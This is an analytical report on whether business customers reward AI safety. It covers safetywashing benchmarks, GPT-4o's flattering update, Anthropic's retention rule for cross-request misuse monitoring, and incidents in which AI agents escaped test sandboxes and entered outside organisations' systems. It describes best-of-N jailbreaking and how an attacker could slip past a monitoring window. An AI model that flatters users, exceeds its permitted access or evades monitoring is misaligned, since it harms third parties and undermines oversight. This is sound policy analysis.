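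The correlation runs from −100%, where one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 100%, where the two are identical. The researchers scored every test so that higher meant safer. A strongly positive correlation means that more capable models automatically look safer, and a strongly negative one means that they look more dangerous.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
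|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers are the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists jailbreaks that people have written | −31% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86% |
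| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on around half of the safety tests mostly tracked general ability. The ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so TruthfulQA measured general ability as well as many tests designed to measure only that. Ren and colleagues call it safetywashing when a company or researcher presents gains in general ability as progress on safety. A buyer who chose a provider by its TruthfulQA score would probably have got the most capable model on the list, which it may have wanted anyway.

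A more accurate model is still safer in one respect, since it gives fewer people bad advice, but customers would have paid for that accuracy even if nobody had called it safety. The table runs from qualities that buyers notice and that improve with ability, at the top, to dangers that grow with ability unless somebody works against them. Jailbreak resistance is in between, with a correlation of −31%. That could easily be chance with no more than 26 models, so the safest reading is that ability alone didn't help. Customers' spending on jailbreak resistance is therefore more valuable than it looks, because it buys something that better models would not have provided by themselves.

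The paper also discusses the criticism that "alignment", the effort to make AI do what people want, has become "business alignment", in which models learn what people prefer in summaries, code and edited text. Ren and colleagues list this among the intuitive arguments they distrust without measurements. Their MT-Bench result supports part of the criticism, since how well a model pleased users depended largely on its ability.

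The exact figures describe models from 2024 and may not hold for current ones, partly because providers have since trained their models much harder against jailbreaks. But in 2025, *The MASK Benchmark*, by Ren and other researchers, reported a similar split. It measured honesty separately from accuracy by establishing what a model believed and then pressuring it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

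### When users reward flattery

Customers can also make a model less safe. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that limited flattery. In a pre-launch trial, a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it.

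Users' reactions contributed to the problem, but their public complaints also helped get the update withdrawn within days, because the flattery was ridiculous enough to notice. People may never notice a model that agrees with them slightly too often, and they may well prefer it. Businesses have better reasons to object, at least for some tasks. A law firm that asks a model to check a contract wants to hear about the mistakes. But the firm may reward flattery too if it judges the model by how much its lawyers enjoy using it.

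### Why companies pay for protection from hackers

The WMDP results for cybersecurity and biosecurity are almost the same. In 2024, more capable models contained more information useful for hacking and for building biological weapons, but customers have responded very differently to the two dangers.

Any company with a computer network can expect hackers to attack it. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft blog post before announcing its Mythos model. The draft warned of models that could "exploit vulnerabilities in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

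Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release and in April 2026 launched Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find weaknesses before attackers do and fix them. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom were among the first partners. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants.

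This is some of the best evidence that commercial work can reduce a larger danger. Many partners build or maintain software that other people depend on, so when they fix a flaw they also protect companies and hospitals that paid nothing. An AI system that tried to escape human control would probably need to break into computers, and these fixes would leave it fewer ways to do so.

The project is weaker evidence that customers will pay for such protection, because Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage to it. Anthropic lists the model's price as $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output, but the free credits make it hard to know how much the partners would have spent at those prices.

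Other evidence suggests that many companies would pay. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) found that start-up founders mostly thought of AI risk as a cybersecurity problem. Erik Bernhardsson, a co-founder of the infrastructure company Modal, said Modal used advanced models to replace some of the work of expensive security consultants. Jean-Denis Greze, a co-founder of the AI assistant company Town, said continuous security monitoring was now worth it, though it hadn't been before.

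Providers are competing for this money. A month before Glasswing began, OpenAI introduced Codex Security, an agent that finds flaws and proposes repairs (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Releases AI Agent Security Tool for Research Preview*, 2026). In September its president, Greg Brockman, led a separate session on its new Astra model's cybersecurity abilities, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was pitching utilities on using AI to defend the electricity grid. If utilities buy it, the people they supply with electricity will benefit too.

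These customers are buying a model that is very good at finding weaknesses, which is also what an attacker wants. A provider that sells cyber defence earns more as its models get better at hacking and as customers become more frightened. Dotan and colleagues point out the irony of buying the solution from the companies that caused the problem. Customers' money gives providers much more reason to sell the defence than to keep the same ability away from criminals. Anthropic restricted Mythos against the wishes of many customers, although it still earned something by charging selected partners for access.

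Repairs also take time. Anthropic says people can't check, report and fix the flaws as quickly as AI finds them. Customers with the staff to install every update will benefit first, while a small hospital may run the old software for years. One founder told Dotan and colleagues that many of the flaws were in older systems, so demand could fall once companies have fixed those.

### Does anyone pay for biological safeguards?

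A biological attack could kill far more people than a cyberattack, but very few companies expect to be the target of one. A bank can't install a security update against a new disease, and an outbreak wouldn't expose its customers' data. Defences such as vaccines and disease surveillance protect whole populations, and governments usually pay for them. The bank also has less reason to pay its AI provider for stricter safeguards, because it can benefit from safeguards that others pay for.

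The market seems to reflect this. The products in the acquisitions table address leaks, hijacked agents and embarrassing answers, and the list of risks in McKinsey's trust survey omitted biological misuse.

Some customers do have a reason to care about biological safeguards. A firm that sells synthetic DNA might want AI models to refuse to help attackers, who could use its product. A retailer with a chatbot on its website would not want a journalist to get weapons advice from it. Governments also buy AI, and protecting the public is part of their job. These customers might reject a provider that has no biological safeguards.

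That would make biological safeguards a minimum requirement for some customers, which is a weak form of commercial demand. The retailer wants to avoid a scandal, and can do so fairly cheaply by limiting its chatbot to questions about shoes. It has no reason to pay more for a safeguard that stops a trained biologist who keeps trying for months than for one that stops a curious journalist. There is little public evidence that any company has paid more for a model, or changed provider, to get the better safeguard. Drug companies and research laboratories are the customers most likely to notice the difference, because a strict safeguard may block some of their legitimate work.

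General resistance to jailbreaks helps reduce larger dangers too, since a trick that makes a retailer's chatbot swear may also work on a question about weapons. But the provider also has to employ biologists to decide which requests are dangerous, build safeguards for those requests and keep testing them against skilled attackers. The retailer gains almost nothing from that extra work.

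## What happens when a safeguard gets in customers' way?

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring companies that used its most capable models to let it keep their prompts and the models' answers for 30 days, so that it could look for misuse. Many of its business customers disliked this safeguard, and by September Anthropic had agreed to let many of the affected companies keep the records themselves.

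### The 30-day rule

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for subjects such as hacking and biology. When those safeguards block a request, an older model answers it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026).

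Such safeguards check each request as it arrives, but some attacks become visible only across many requests, as Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. If each variation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, an attacker who sends 500 has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. A system that deletes each request immediately could block hundreds of them without detecting that they all came from the same person.

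Other attackers split a task into innocent-looking parts. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A company's own security staff might ask either question, so only the combination looks suspicious.

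Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider has no stored records to connect. Anthropic therefore made data retention mandatory for everyone who used the new models, including customers who reached them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Forrester pointed out that this overrode ZDR agreements customers had already negotiated. Customers could avoid the rule only by staying on Anthropic's older models, where the agreements still applied.

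By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flagged possible harm, and each access was recorded in a log the reviewers could not alter. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

### Why customers objected

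Microsoft sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, but the day after Fable 5 launched, it told its own employees not to use the model for work (*Zero, with an asterisk*, 2026). *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) also reports that Microsoft restricted internal use because of Anthropic's data retention requirement.

*While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an adviser to companies adopting AI, who said that many had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule. The adviser spoke anonymously because their firm works closely with Anthropic, which makes it less likely that they were exaggerating to hurt the company. But the head of security at one customer, the payments company Stripe, praised Anthropic for being open about how it handled and kept data, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic requires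 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*.

Many of the objections were practical. If a bank lets Anthropic store its data, one more company holds that data, so the bank may have to notify its customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy its own rules on storage and auditing. Buying through an already approved cloud company did not initially solve this. In June Amazon warned customers of its Bedrock service that data they agreed to have retained would leave Amazon's "data and security boundary", according to *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic*. The arrangement seems to have changed since then. According to Anthropic's current instructions, data retained through Bedrock stays with Amazon.

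Customers also faced restrictions on who could read their files. A law firm's files contain privileged material, and a drug company's contain safety reports that only certain people may read. An Anthropic reviewer might not be one of them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation allows companies to store personal data under certain conditions, but meeting them takes time and legal work. Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates the regulation is too strong as a general statement.

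Some executives feared for their trade secrets. In July Satya Nadella of Microsoft warned that companies that pay for AI also reveal their knowledge to it. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, gave a similar warning. Both men's companies sell AI products, so they had an interest in making customers nervous about Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI say they don't train on business customers' data without permission.

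Few of these critics disputed that the monitoring would catch misuse. Anthropic says that customers generally understood its safety value, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use the models under the rule. If the monitoring stops a hacker from using a bank's account to attack a hospital, the hospital gets most of the benefit, but the bank has had to rewrite its contracts.

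Within two weeks of the launch, the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. The government later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The retention rule was still in force when the models returned.

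### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's reply

In a risk report that August, Anthropic said the rule would pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to Axios.

The following week, on 19 August, a competitor, OpenAI, previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) contrasts this with "recent frontier-model deployments" that required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content, and says OpenAI designed the system so that the company could keep offering zero data retention.

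OpenAI agreed with Anthropic that some serious risks appear only when a system examines many interactions together. Customers who wanted privacy were choosing between two companies that both meant to monitor them across conversations, and OpenAI competed over who would hold the data rather than over whether monitoring was necessary.

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which stores the data in cloud accounts that customers control. OpenAI's preview 13 days earlier may well have hurried the announcement, but it can't have prompted the whole design. Eight members of a group representing the security chiefs of large American banks had spent months working on it with Anthropic, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

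Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the 100 largest American companies and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security describes these customers as a self-selected group of large buyers. A small company that disliked the rule could switch to a competitor but was much less likely to help design the replacement.

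### Who holds the data and who reads the alerts

The two replacements have a lot in common. They differ most in what the provider learns when its software finds something.

| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Anthropic or a cloud company | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud account |
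| Who holds the encryption keys | Some customers can hold their own | The customer, if OpenAI stores the data | The customer, if it chooses to |
| Who investigates an alert | Approved reviewers at Anthropic | The customer, while OpenAI decides whether to act against the account | The customer |
| What the provider's staff learn | The contents of flagged conversations | The type and severity of the alert | Anthropic doesn't specify |
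| Who pays | No separate charge announced | No price announced | Anthropic charges nothing, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage and transfers |

Suppose a thief steals a bank employee's login and spends two weeks using the model to look for a way into a hospital's network. Under the June rule, Anthropic's software could connect the requests, and an Anthropic reviewer could then read them. With EFS, Anthropic's software analyses records in the bank's cloud account and sends the alert to the bank, whose staff must investigate it. With OpenAI's system, the bank gets the full alert and OpenAI gets a short signal, such as a warning that the account shows severe signs of a cyberattack. OpenAI can act on that signal, and if the bank thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, the bank can share the conversations in an appeal.

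EFS did not enter public beta, which let customers try it before Anthropic had finished it, until 24 November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026). OpenAI had planned to start introducing its system in September and to publish a technical paper that month, but there is little public evidence of its progress.

Both companies offered privacy-conscious customers a model in the meantime. OpenAI kept its existing ZDR arrangements, under which it checks each interaction separately. Anthropic gave eligible customers temporary ZDR on Fable. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that these customers may use it for their own internal business applications and that Anthropic can withdraw it, for example in response to misuse. Anthropic still requires everyone else to accept 30-day storage.

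### Did customers weaken the safeguard?

Before June, a customer with ZDR had no monitoring across its conversations. EFS adds it, so a bank that switches from the old arrangement is monitored more than before. If Anthropic had never imposed its unpopular rule, banks would have had much less reason to help design a system that monitored them.

Customers also improved on the June rule in some ways. If a rule keeps hospitals and law firms from using a model, its provider can't monitor them. They might use a competitor's model instead, or one they can download and run on computers they control, which Forlini reports some companies are considering. No provider would monitor their use of a downloaded model. EFS may therefore catch more misuse than a stricter system that many companies refuse to use.

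A customer's own staff may also judge an alert better than an outsider would. If someone at a bank asks how to break into its payment system, the bank can check whether that person is a thief or an employee hired to test its defences, which an outsider can't easily tell. Keeping each company's records in its own cloud account also prevents a hacker who broke into Anthropic from finding them all in one place.

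But Anthropic gave up access to some useful information. Forrester says Anthropic wanted the stored data partly to discover new jailbreaks and reduce false alarms. If an attacker finds a new jailbreak while using one bank's account, knowing about it would help Anthropic protect its other customers. With EFS, Anthropic's reviewers may not see the jailbreak unless the bank tells them. Once the bank has dealt with its own problem, it has little to gain from reporting the jailbreak.

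The system may also miss attackers who spread their work across companies or over time. Anthropic says effective detection requires comparing activity across accounts, but it doesn't explain in its announcement whether EFS can compare records held by different companies. The announcement also omits the length of the "rolling window" of traffic that the system examines, as Help Net Security noticed. If the window were seven days, an attacker who took one step every eight days would never have two steps in it at once. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the length, but without it, customers and outside experts can't judge how well the system works.

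The temporary arrangement is the clearest case of a weakened safeguard. For at least the 12 weeks between the announcement and the beta, eligible customers could use Fable without the cross-request monitoring that Anthropic had called essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. Anthropic could choose which customers were eligible, and its safeguards still checked each request. But it accepted a gap in its defences that it had tried to close in June, and customers' objections are the obvious reason.

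### When the danger is inside the customer

How well EFS works depends heavily on who is misusing the model. If someone steals an employee's login, the company wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does, because the thief is using the company's account and may attack its systems next. The company also wants to stop an AI agent that starts deleting its files as much as Anthropic does. Customers therefore have a strong reason to investigate these alerts quickly.

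An employee who uses the company's account to plan an attack on strangers is a harder case. The company would almost certainly want the planning to stop, but it might dismiss the employee quietly to avoid a scandal, leaving them free to try again elsewhere. The employee might also work in the department that receives the alerts or manages the stored records.

The system is weakest when the company itself is malicious, because EFS would send the alert to the people who caused it. A criminal group could set up a business, or a foreign intelligence service could use one as a front. A large bank is very unlikely to be such a front, but smaller and less familiar companies will be harder to vet as EFS becomes widely available. Some products built on Claude can already offer temporary ZDR to their own business customers, which puts another company between Anthropic and the person using its model.

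OpenAI's design handles this better in principle, because OpenAI learns the type and severity of an alert and can act without the customer's cooperation. Anthropic could add a similar signal without reading anyone's conversations. EFS looks for stolen logins and attempts to develop biological weapons, but the announcement doesn't say what happens if a customer ignores such an alert. This hardly matters if a bank has lost a password, but it could matter more than anything else in the design if someone is planning a biological attack. The customers who helped design EFS had little financial reason to ask about it.

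Customers made the monitoring acceptable to companies that would otherwise have avoided it, and probably better at catching people who harm those companies. They also made it easier for a dishonest customer to escape notice.

### What the safeguards cost Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, after growing 144% the quarter before, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The retention rule, which applied for most of the third quarter, may have contributed to the slowdown, but so may several other things that happened at about the same time.

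Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown. The export restrictions had interrupted sales of Anthropic's newest models just after their release. Mowshowitz adds that people disliked several of its other recent models, that OpenAI's Astra was impressive and that some people thought demand was seasonally weak. He also lists Fable's data retention as a cause, and notes that Anthropic discusses it in the October prospectus. None of the reported figures separates the effect of data retention from the other causes. Anthropic had also more than doubled its revenue in one quarter, which would have been hard to repeat under any data rules.

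Anthropic had good reason to worry about losing customers even if few had left. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company's customers can leave at any time, while it owes billions of dollars for computing power. By the end of September it had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A provider with commitments this large will take a complaint from every large American bank very seriously.

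Enforcing rules against customers has a more visible price. Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus, filed on 2 November, that customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*, 2026). Revenue for those months was $33.2 billion, so the flagged customers paid about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

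The figure doesn't measure what enforcement has cost or will cost. Anthropic said that stricter enforcement might affect its growth but did not predict by how much, and some flagged customers may start following the rules and keep paying. The figure also doesn't measure dangerous use, because Anthropic's policies cover where customers may use its models as well as what they may do with them. It might include customers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services as well as hackers.

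Still, the figure shows that Anthropic faces a milder version of Meta's problem with fraudulent advertisers. Customers that break the rules still pay, so the harder a provider looks for them, the more revenue it will find that it ought to give up. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its published enforcement data (Anthropic, 2026), but many of them probably brought in little or no money. Banning an account that pays millions of dollars is a much better test of whether a provider will put its rules before its revenue.

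### Start-ups and the proposal to slow down

Slowing AI development would affect customers more than any rule about storing data, because it could delay the better models they are waiting for. OpenAI said in August that it had paused some work on training new models because of safety concerns. By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had pledged to slow development, which worried some of their start-up customers (Hornstein, *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*).

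A start-up that sells an AI accountant may have promised its investors that the product will soon handle complicated tax returns, which today's models get wrong. If safety work delays the next model by a year, the start-up may run out of money before it arrives. The extra safety would benefit everyone, including competitors that can afford to wait.

A slowdown could help other start-ups, since a more capable model might do by itself what they now charge for. If Anthropic slowed down alone, its customers could move to whichever provider had the better model. Even nervous customers would gain little by leaving if every leading provider slowed down at once, which is one advantage of the industry-wide approach Anthropic prefers. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes using AI to speed up AI development as central to its business, and says the company would lose to its rivals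 if it failed at this. Investors reading that would not expect Anthropic to slow down alone for long.

The evidence on customers is thin. Some start-ups were worried, but that doesn't mean any of them changed provider. Their worry does suggest that providers can't expect customers to reward them for slowing down.

### The Pentagon as a customer

The strongest objection to Anthropic's rules came from the US Department of Defense, even though governments might seem more likely than companies to value safeguards for third parties. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not let it use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

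In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. The two restrictions cost Anthropic more than $200 million in government contracts, according to ConductAtlas (2026). OpenAI took the Pentagon contract and said the contract had the same protections. If so, their wording or enforcement probably differed, since the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI but punished Anthropic.

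Losing $200 million did little damage to Anthropic, which earned $33.2 billion in nine months. The designation was more threatening because it could affect other customers, a kind of pressure no ordinary customer can put on a provider. A company that makes fighter jet parts, for example, now has to consider whether using Claude could endanger its own Pentagon contracts, even if it doesn't object to Anthropic's restrictions.

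Most other customers do not seem to have left. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, just after the dispute. A provider can therefore refuse a very powerful customer and keep growing quickly, at least when its other customers don't need what that customer wanted. The growth isn't evidence that companies admired Anthropic's stand, since most probably wanted the model for their own work and had no plans for autonomous weapons.

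On 26 March a federal judge, Rita Lin, blocked the designation and ruled that it violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. ConductAtlas concludes that the ruling makes a company's decision to maintain AI safeguards protected speech, but one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. In its prospectus that autumn, Anthropic still warned investors that the president's order and the designation might cost it material revenue, and that the government could change its view of the company again.

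## Do customers leave an AI company after a safety failure?

A provider can lose customers by enforcing a safeguard, but it could lose more by lacking one if businesses leave providers whose models do harm. Recent events have given them reasons to leave. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and later produced sexualised images of real people. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. Some businesses have also adopted cheap models whose safeguards did badly in published tests. There is little sign that many business customers left a provider over any of this, though some changed how they used AI.

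### What would count as punishment

Customers can punish a provider by cancelling, buying less, insisting on a discount or demanding new terms. A provider can keep growing even while some customers do these things. If it usually gains 1,000 customers a month and gains only 600 after a scandal, it is still growing, but the scandal may have reduced that month's gain by 400. The drop could also be seasonal, such as a holiday lull. To tell whether the scandal was responsible, we need to estimate what would have happened without it, based on the earlier trend or on a similar company that had no scandal.

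The best independent figures come from Ramp, which provides businesses with payment cards and pays their bills, so it can see which AI companies they pay. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a sample of more than 85,000 American businesses, and any payment to an AI company during a month counts as adoption. This doesn't measure how much each business spends, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) points out. A company that cut its spending on Claude from $1 million to $20 would still count as an Anthropic customer.

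That limitation is serious because *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. If a few large customers left, revenue could fall sharply with almost no change in the share of businesses that pay. Customers on annual contracts may also have to wait months before they can leave, so some departures over a July 2026 failure might not appear until 2027.

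Many businesses also use more than one provider. *Anthropic's breakout month* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2026, twice the share a year earlier. By October the share must have been at least 28%, since 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, but only 56.8% paid for any AI. These customers can quickly move work between the two providers without cancelling either.

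### Grok and Hitler

On 8 July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to people's posts on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the posts, apologised and blamed faulty instructions that had been active for about 16 hours. On 9 July it launched its new model, Grok 4. On 14 July the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

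Businesses kept signing up too. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that xAI's share of businesses grew by 0.94 percentage points in July 2026, its fastest growth since July 2025. July 2025, the month of the Hitler posts, was therefore one of xAI's best months for business growth. The launch of Grok 4 that month probably explains the growth, and xAI might have gained even more customers without the scandal.

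At least one customer held back temporarily. The General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for US government agencies, had been about to offer them Grok but dropped the plan after the Hitler posts, WIRED reported that August. In September it signed a deal anyway, reportedly after the White House intervened, letting agencies buy Grok for 42 cents each for 18 months. OpenAI and Anthropic had each just offered their models to the government for $1, and Google for 47 cents, so the low price was probably not a penalty for the posts. The posts seem to have delayed the deal by a couple of months.

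### Grok and the undressed photographs

The second failure did far more harm. Around the end of 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, mostly women but also some children, and Grok often did so in public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

X's first response, on 9 January 2026, was to limit Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom, which can fine a platform up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, opened an investigation. On 14 January California's attorney general opened another, and X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access over the next few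 weeks, after X gave them assurances. Reporters at Reuters could still get Grok to produce such images in late January.

The timing suggests that governments caused most of these changes. Three US senators also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Both apps stayed, although Apple and Google may have pressured Musk privately. An app store can threaten a chatbot company much more effectively than a business customer can, because removal cuts the company off from new users on most phones.

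Business customers put no visible pressure on xAI. On the day Ofcom opened its investigation, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said Grok would soon run on the Pentagon's networks. xAI had announced a $20 billion investment less than a week earlier.

xAI has since become part of SpaceX, under the name SpaceXAI. Ramp's figures imply that about 3% of businesses paid it in June 2026 and 4% in July. In October its share rose by 2.2 points to 6.3%, which Kharazian credits largely to a good coding tool and a popular agent. He calls it the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data. Some businesses may have left in January and others joined later, which these figures can't rule out. SpaceXAI also remains much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, and its reputation could be one reason.

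Still, a company that buys Grok to write software has little to fear from the images on X. Advertisers left X after their logos appeared beside the offensive posts, but the pictures of women whom Grok has undressed don't appear beside the names of companies that use Grok for office work.

### Agents that broke into other people's systems

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. The company had reported the attack to the police but didn't know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped from an isolated test environment.

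The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, the company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. It had missed a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet.

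More disclosures followed in September and October. The table shows how long some of the affected organisations waited to learn what had happened.

| What happened | Who was affected | When the provider disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 21 July, five days after Hugging Face announced the attack itself |
| Claude entered outside systems during security tests | Three organisations | 30 July |
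| Claude did the same in January 2026 | A fourth organisation | 9 September, after Anthropic found the case in August |
| OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites in the summer | Federal agencies, including the Department of Education | 25 September |
| Claude took unintended actions on real websites | Organisations including federal, state and local agencies | 9 October |

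The fourth organisation in Anthropic's tests therefore waited at least six months. By 26 September OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about its agents, as TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports.

Most of the known harm was small. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the federal incidents did not appear to have revealed any nonpublic information. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases it describes had minimal real-world effects. Customers might respond very differently to a severe failure, such as an agent shutting down a hospital.

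As victims, the affected organisations had little commercial power over the providers. Hugging Face could not recover its losses by cancelling a subscription to the agent that attacked it. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences and for details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He could make such a request publicly because he runs a well-known company. A small organisation on OpenAI's list of more than 100 would have found it much harder to get attention.

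### What the customers did

If many businesses had left over these incidents, Ramp's figures should show at least a pause in growth, and they do for Anthropic. The September figures below are calculated from Ramp's October figures and the changes it reported that month.

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI | Events that may have affected them |
|---|---|---|---|
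| June | 42.4% | 39.5% | Anthropic launches Fable 5, then withdraws it temporarily |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% | First disclosures by both companies |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% | Price cuts and summer holidays |
| September | About 43.7% | About 40.6% | More disclosures by both; OpenAI launches Astra |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% | Anthropic discloses actions on government websites |

If Anthropic had kept growing by 1.1 percentage points a month, as it did in July, it would have reached 45.7% in September, about 2 points higher than it did. That gap is roughly the largest loss of customers these figures could support, and it assumes that nothing else slowed Anthropic's growth.

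Many things besides safety incidents could also have affected what customers bought. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that new adoption was slowing across the market in August. Many customers disliked Anthropic's rule about keeping their data, and OpenAI had a new model to sell in September. OpenAI's share rose by about 0.8 points that month, even though it disclosed several groups of incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes six of them as the first under OpenAI's new disclosure policy. Anthropic then gained 1.1 points in October, the month of its disclosure about government websites. These figures show no clear sign that the incidents had a large effect on customers' choices.

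Spending figures don't clearly show whether customers left, either. In August the median AI spending of the top 1% of firms fell by 9.7%, to $7,205 per employee. But engineers often take holidays in August, and both companies had cut their prices. By the time Ramp published the figures, the average price of a million tokens had dropped 41% from its March peak. Some firms had also begun making cheaper models the default for their staff. By October the same measure of spending had risen to $10,200.

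Anthropic's revenue for July to September was about 12 times that of the same months of 2025. Growth slowed sharply from the previous quarter, but there are several explanations for this besides the incidents. Anthropic went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million, which Nolan reports the company attributed mainly to expensive short-term computing. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. An investor who saw only the loss might wrongly conclude that customers had left.

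*It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* (Palazzolo) reports that large customers have been renegotiating their annual contracts with AI developers. Some may have asked for better protection from misbehaving agents. But falling prices alone could explain the renegotiations, so unless the new terms become public, we can't tell whether customers are punishing developers for safety failures.

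Customers did become more careful about their own use of agents. VentureBeat surveyed organisations that deploy autonomous agents and asked whether they let agents change the software they run their business on without a person's approval, or planned to within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that yes answers fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. A 19-point drop in one month is suspiciously large, and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of companies. But the drop fits the timing of the first disclosures, and requiring approval is a sensible response because it protects the buyer's own systems immediately and lets the buyer keep its subscription.

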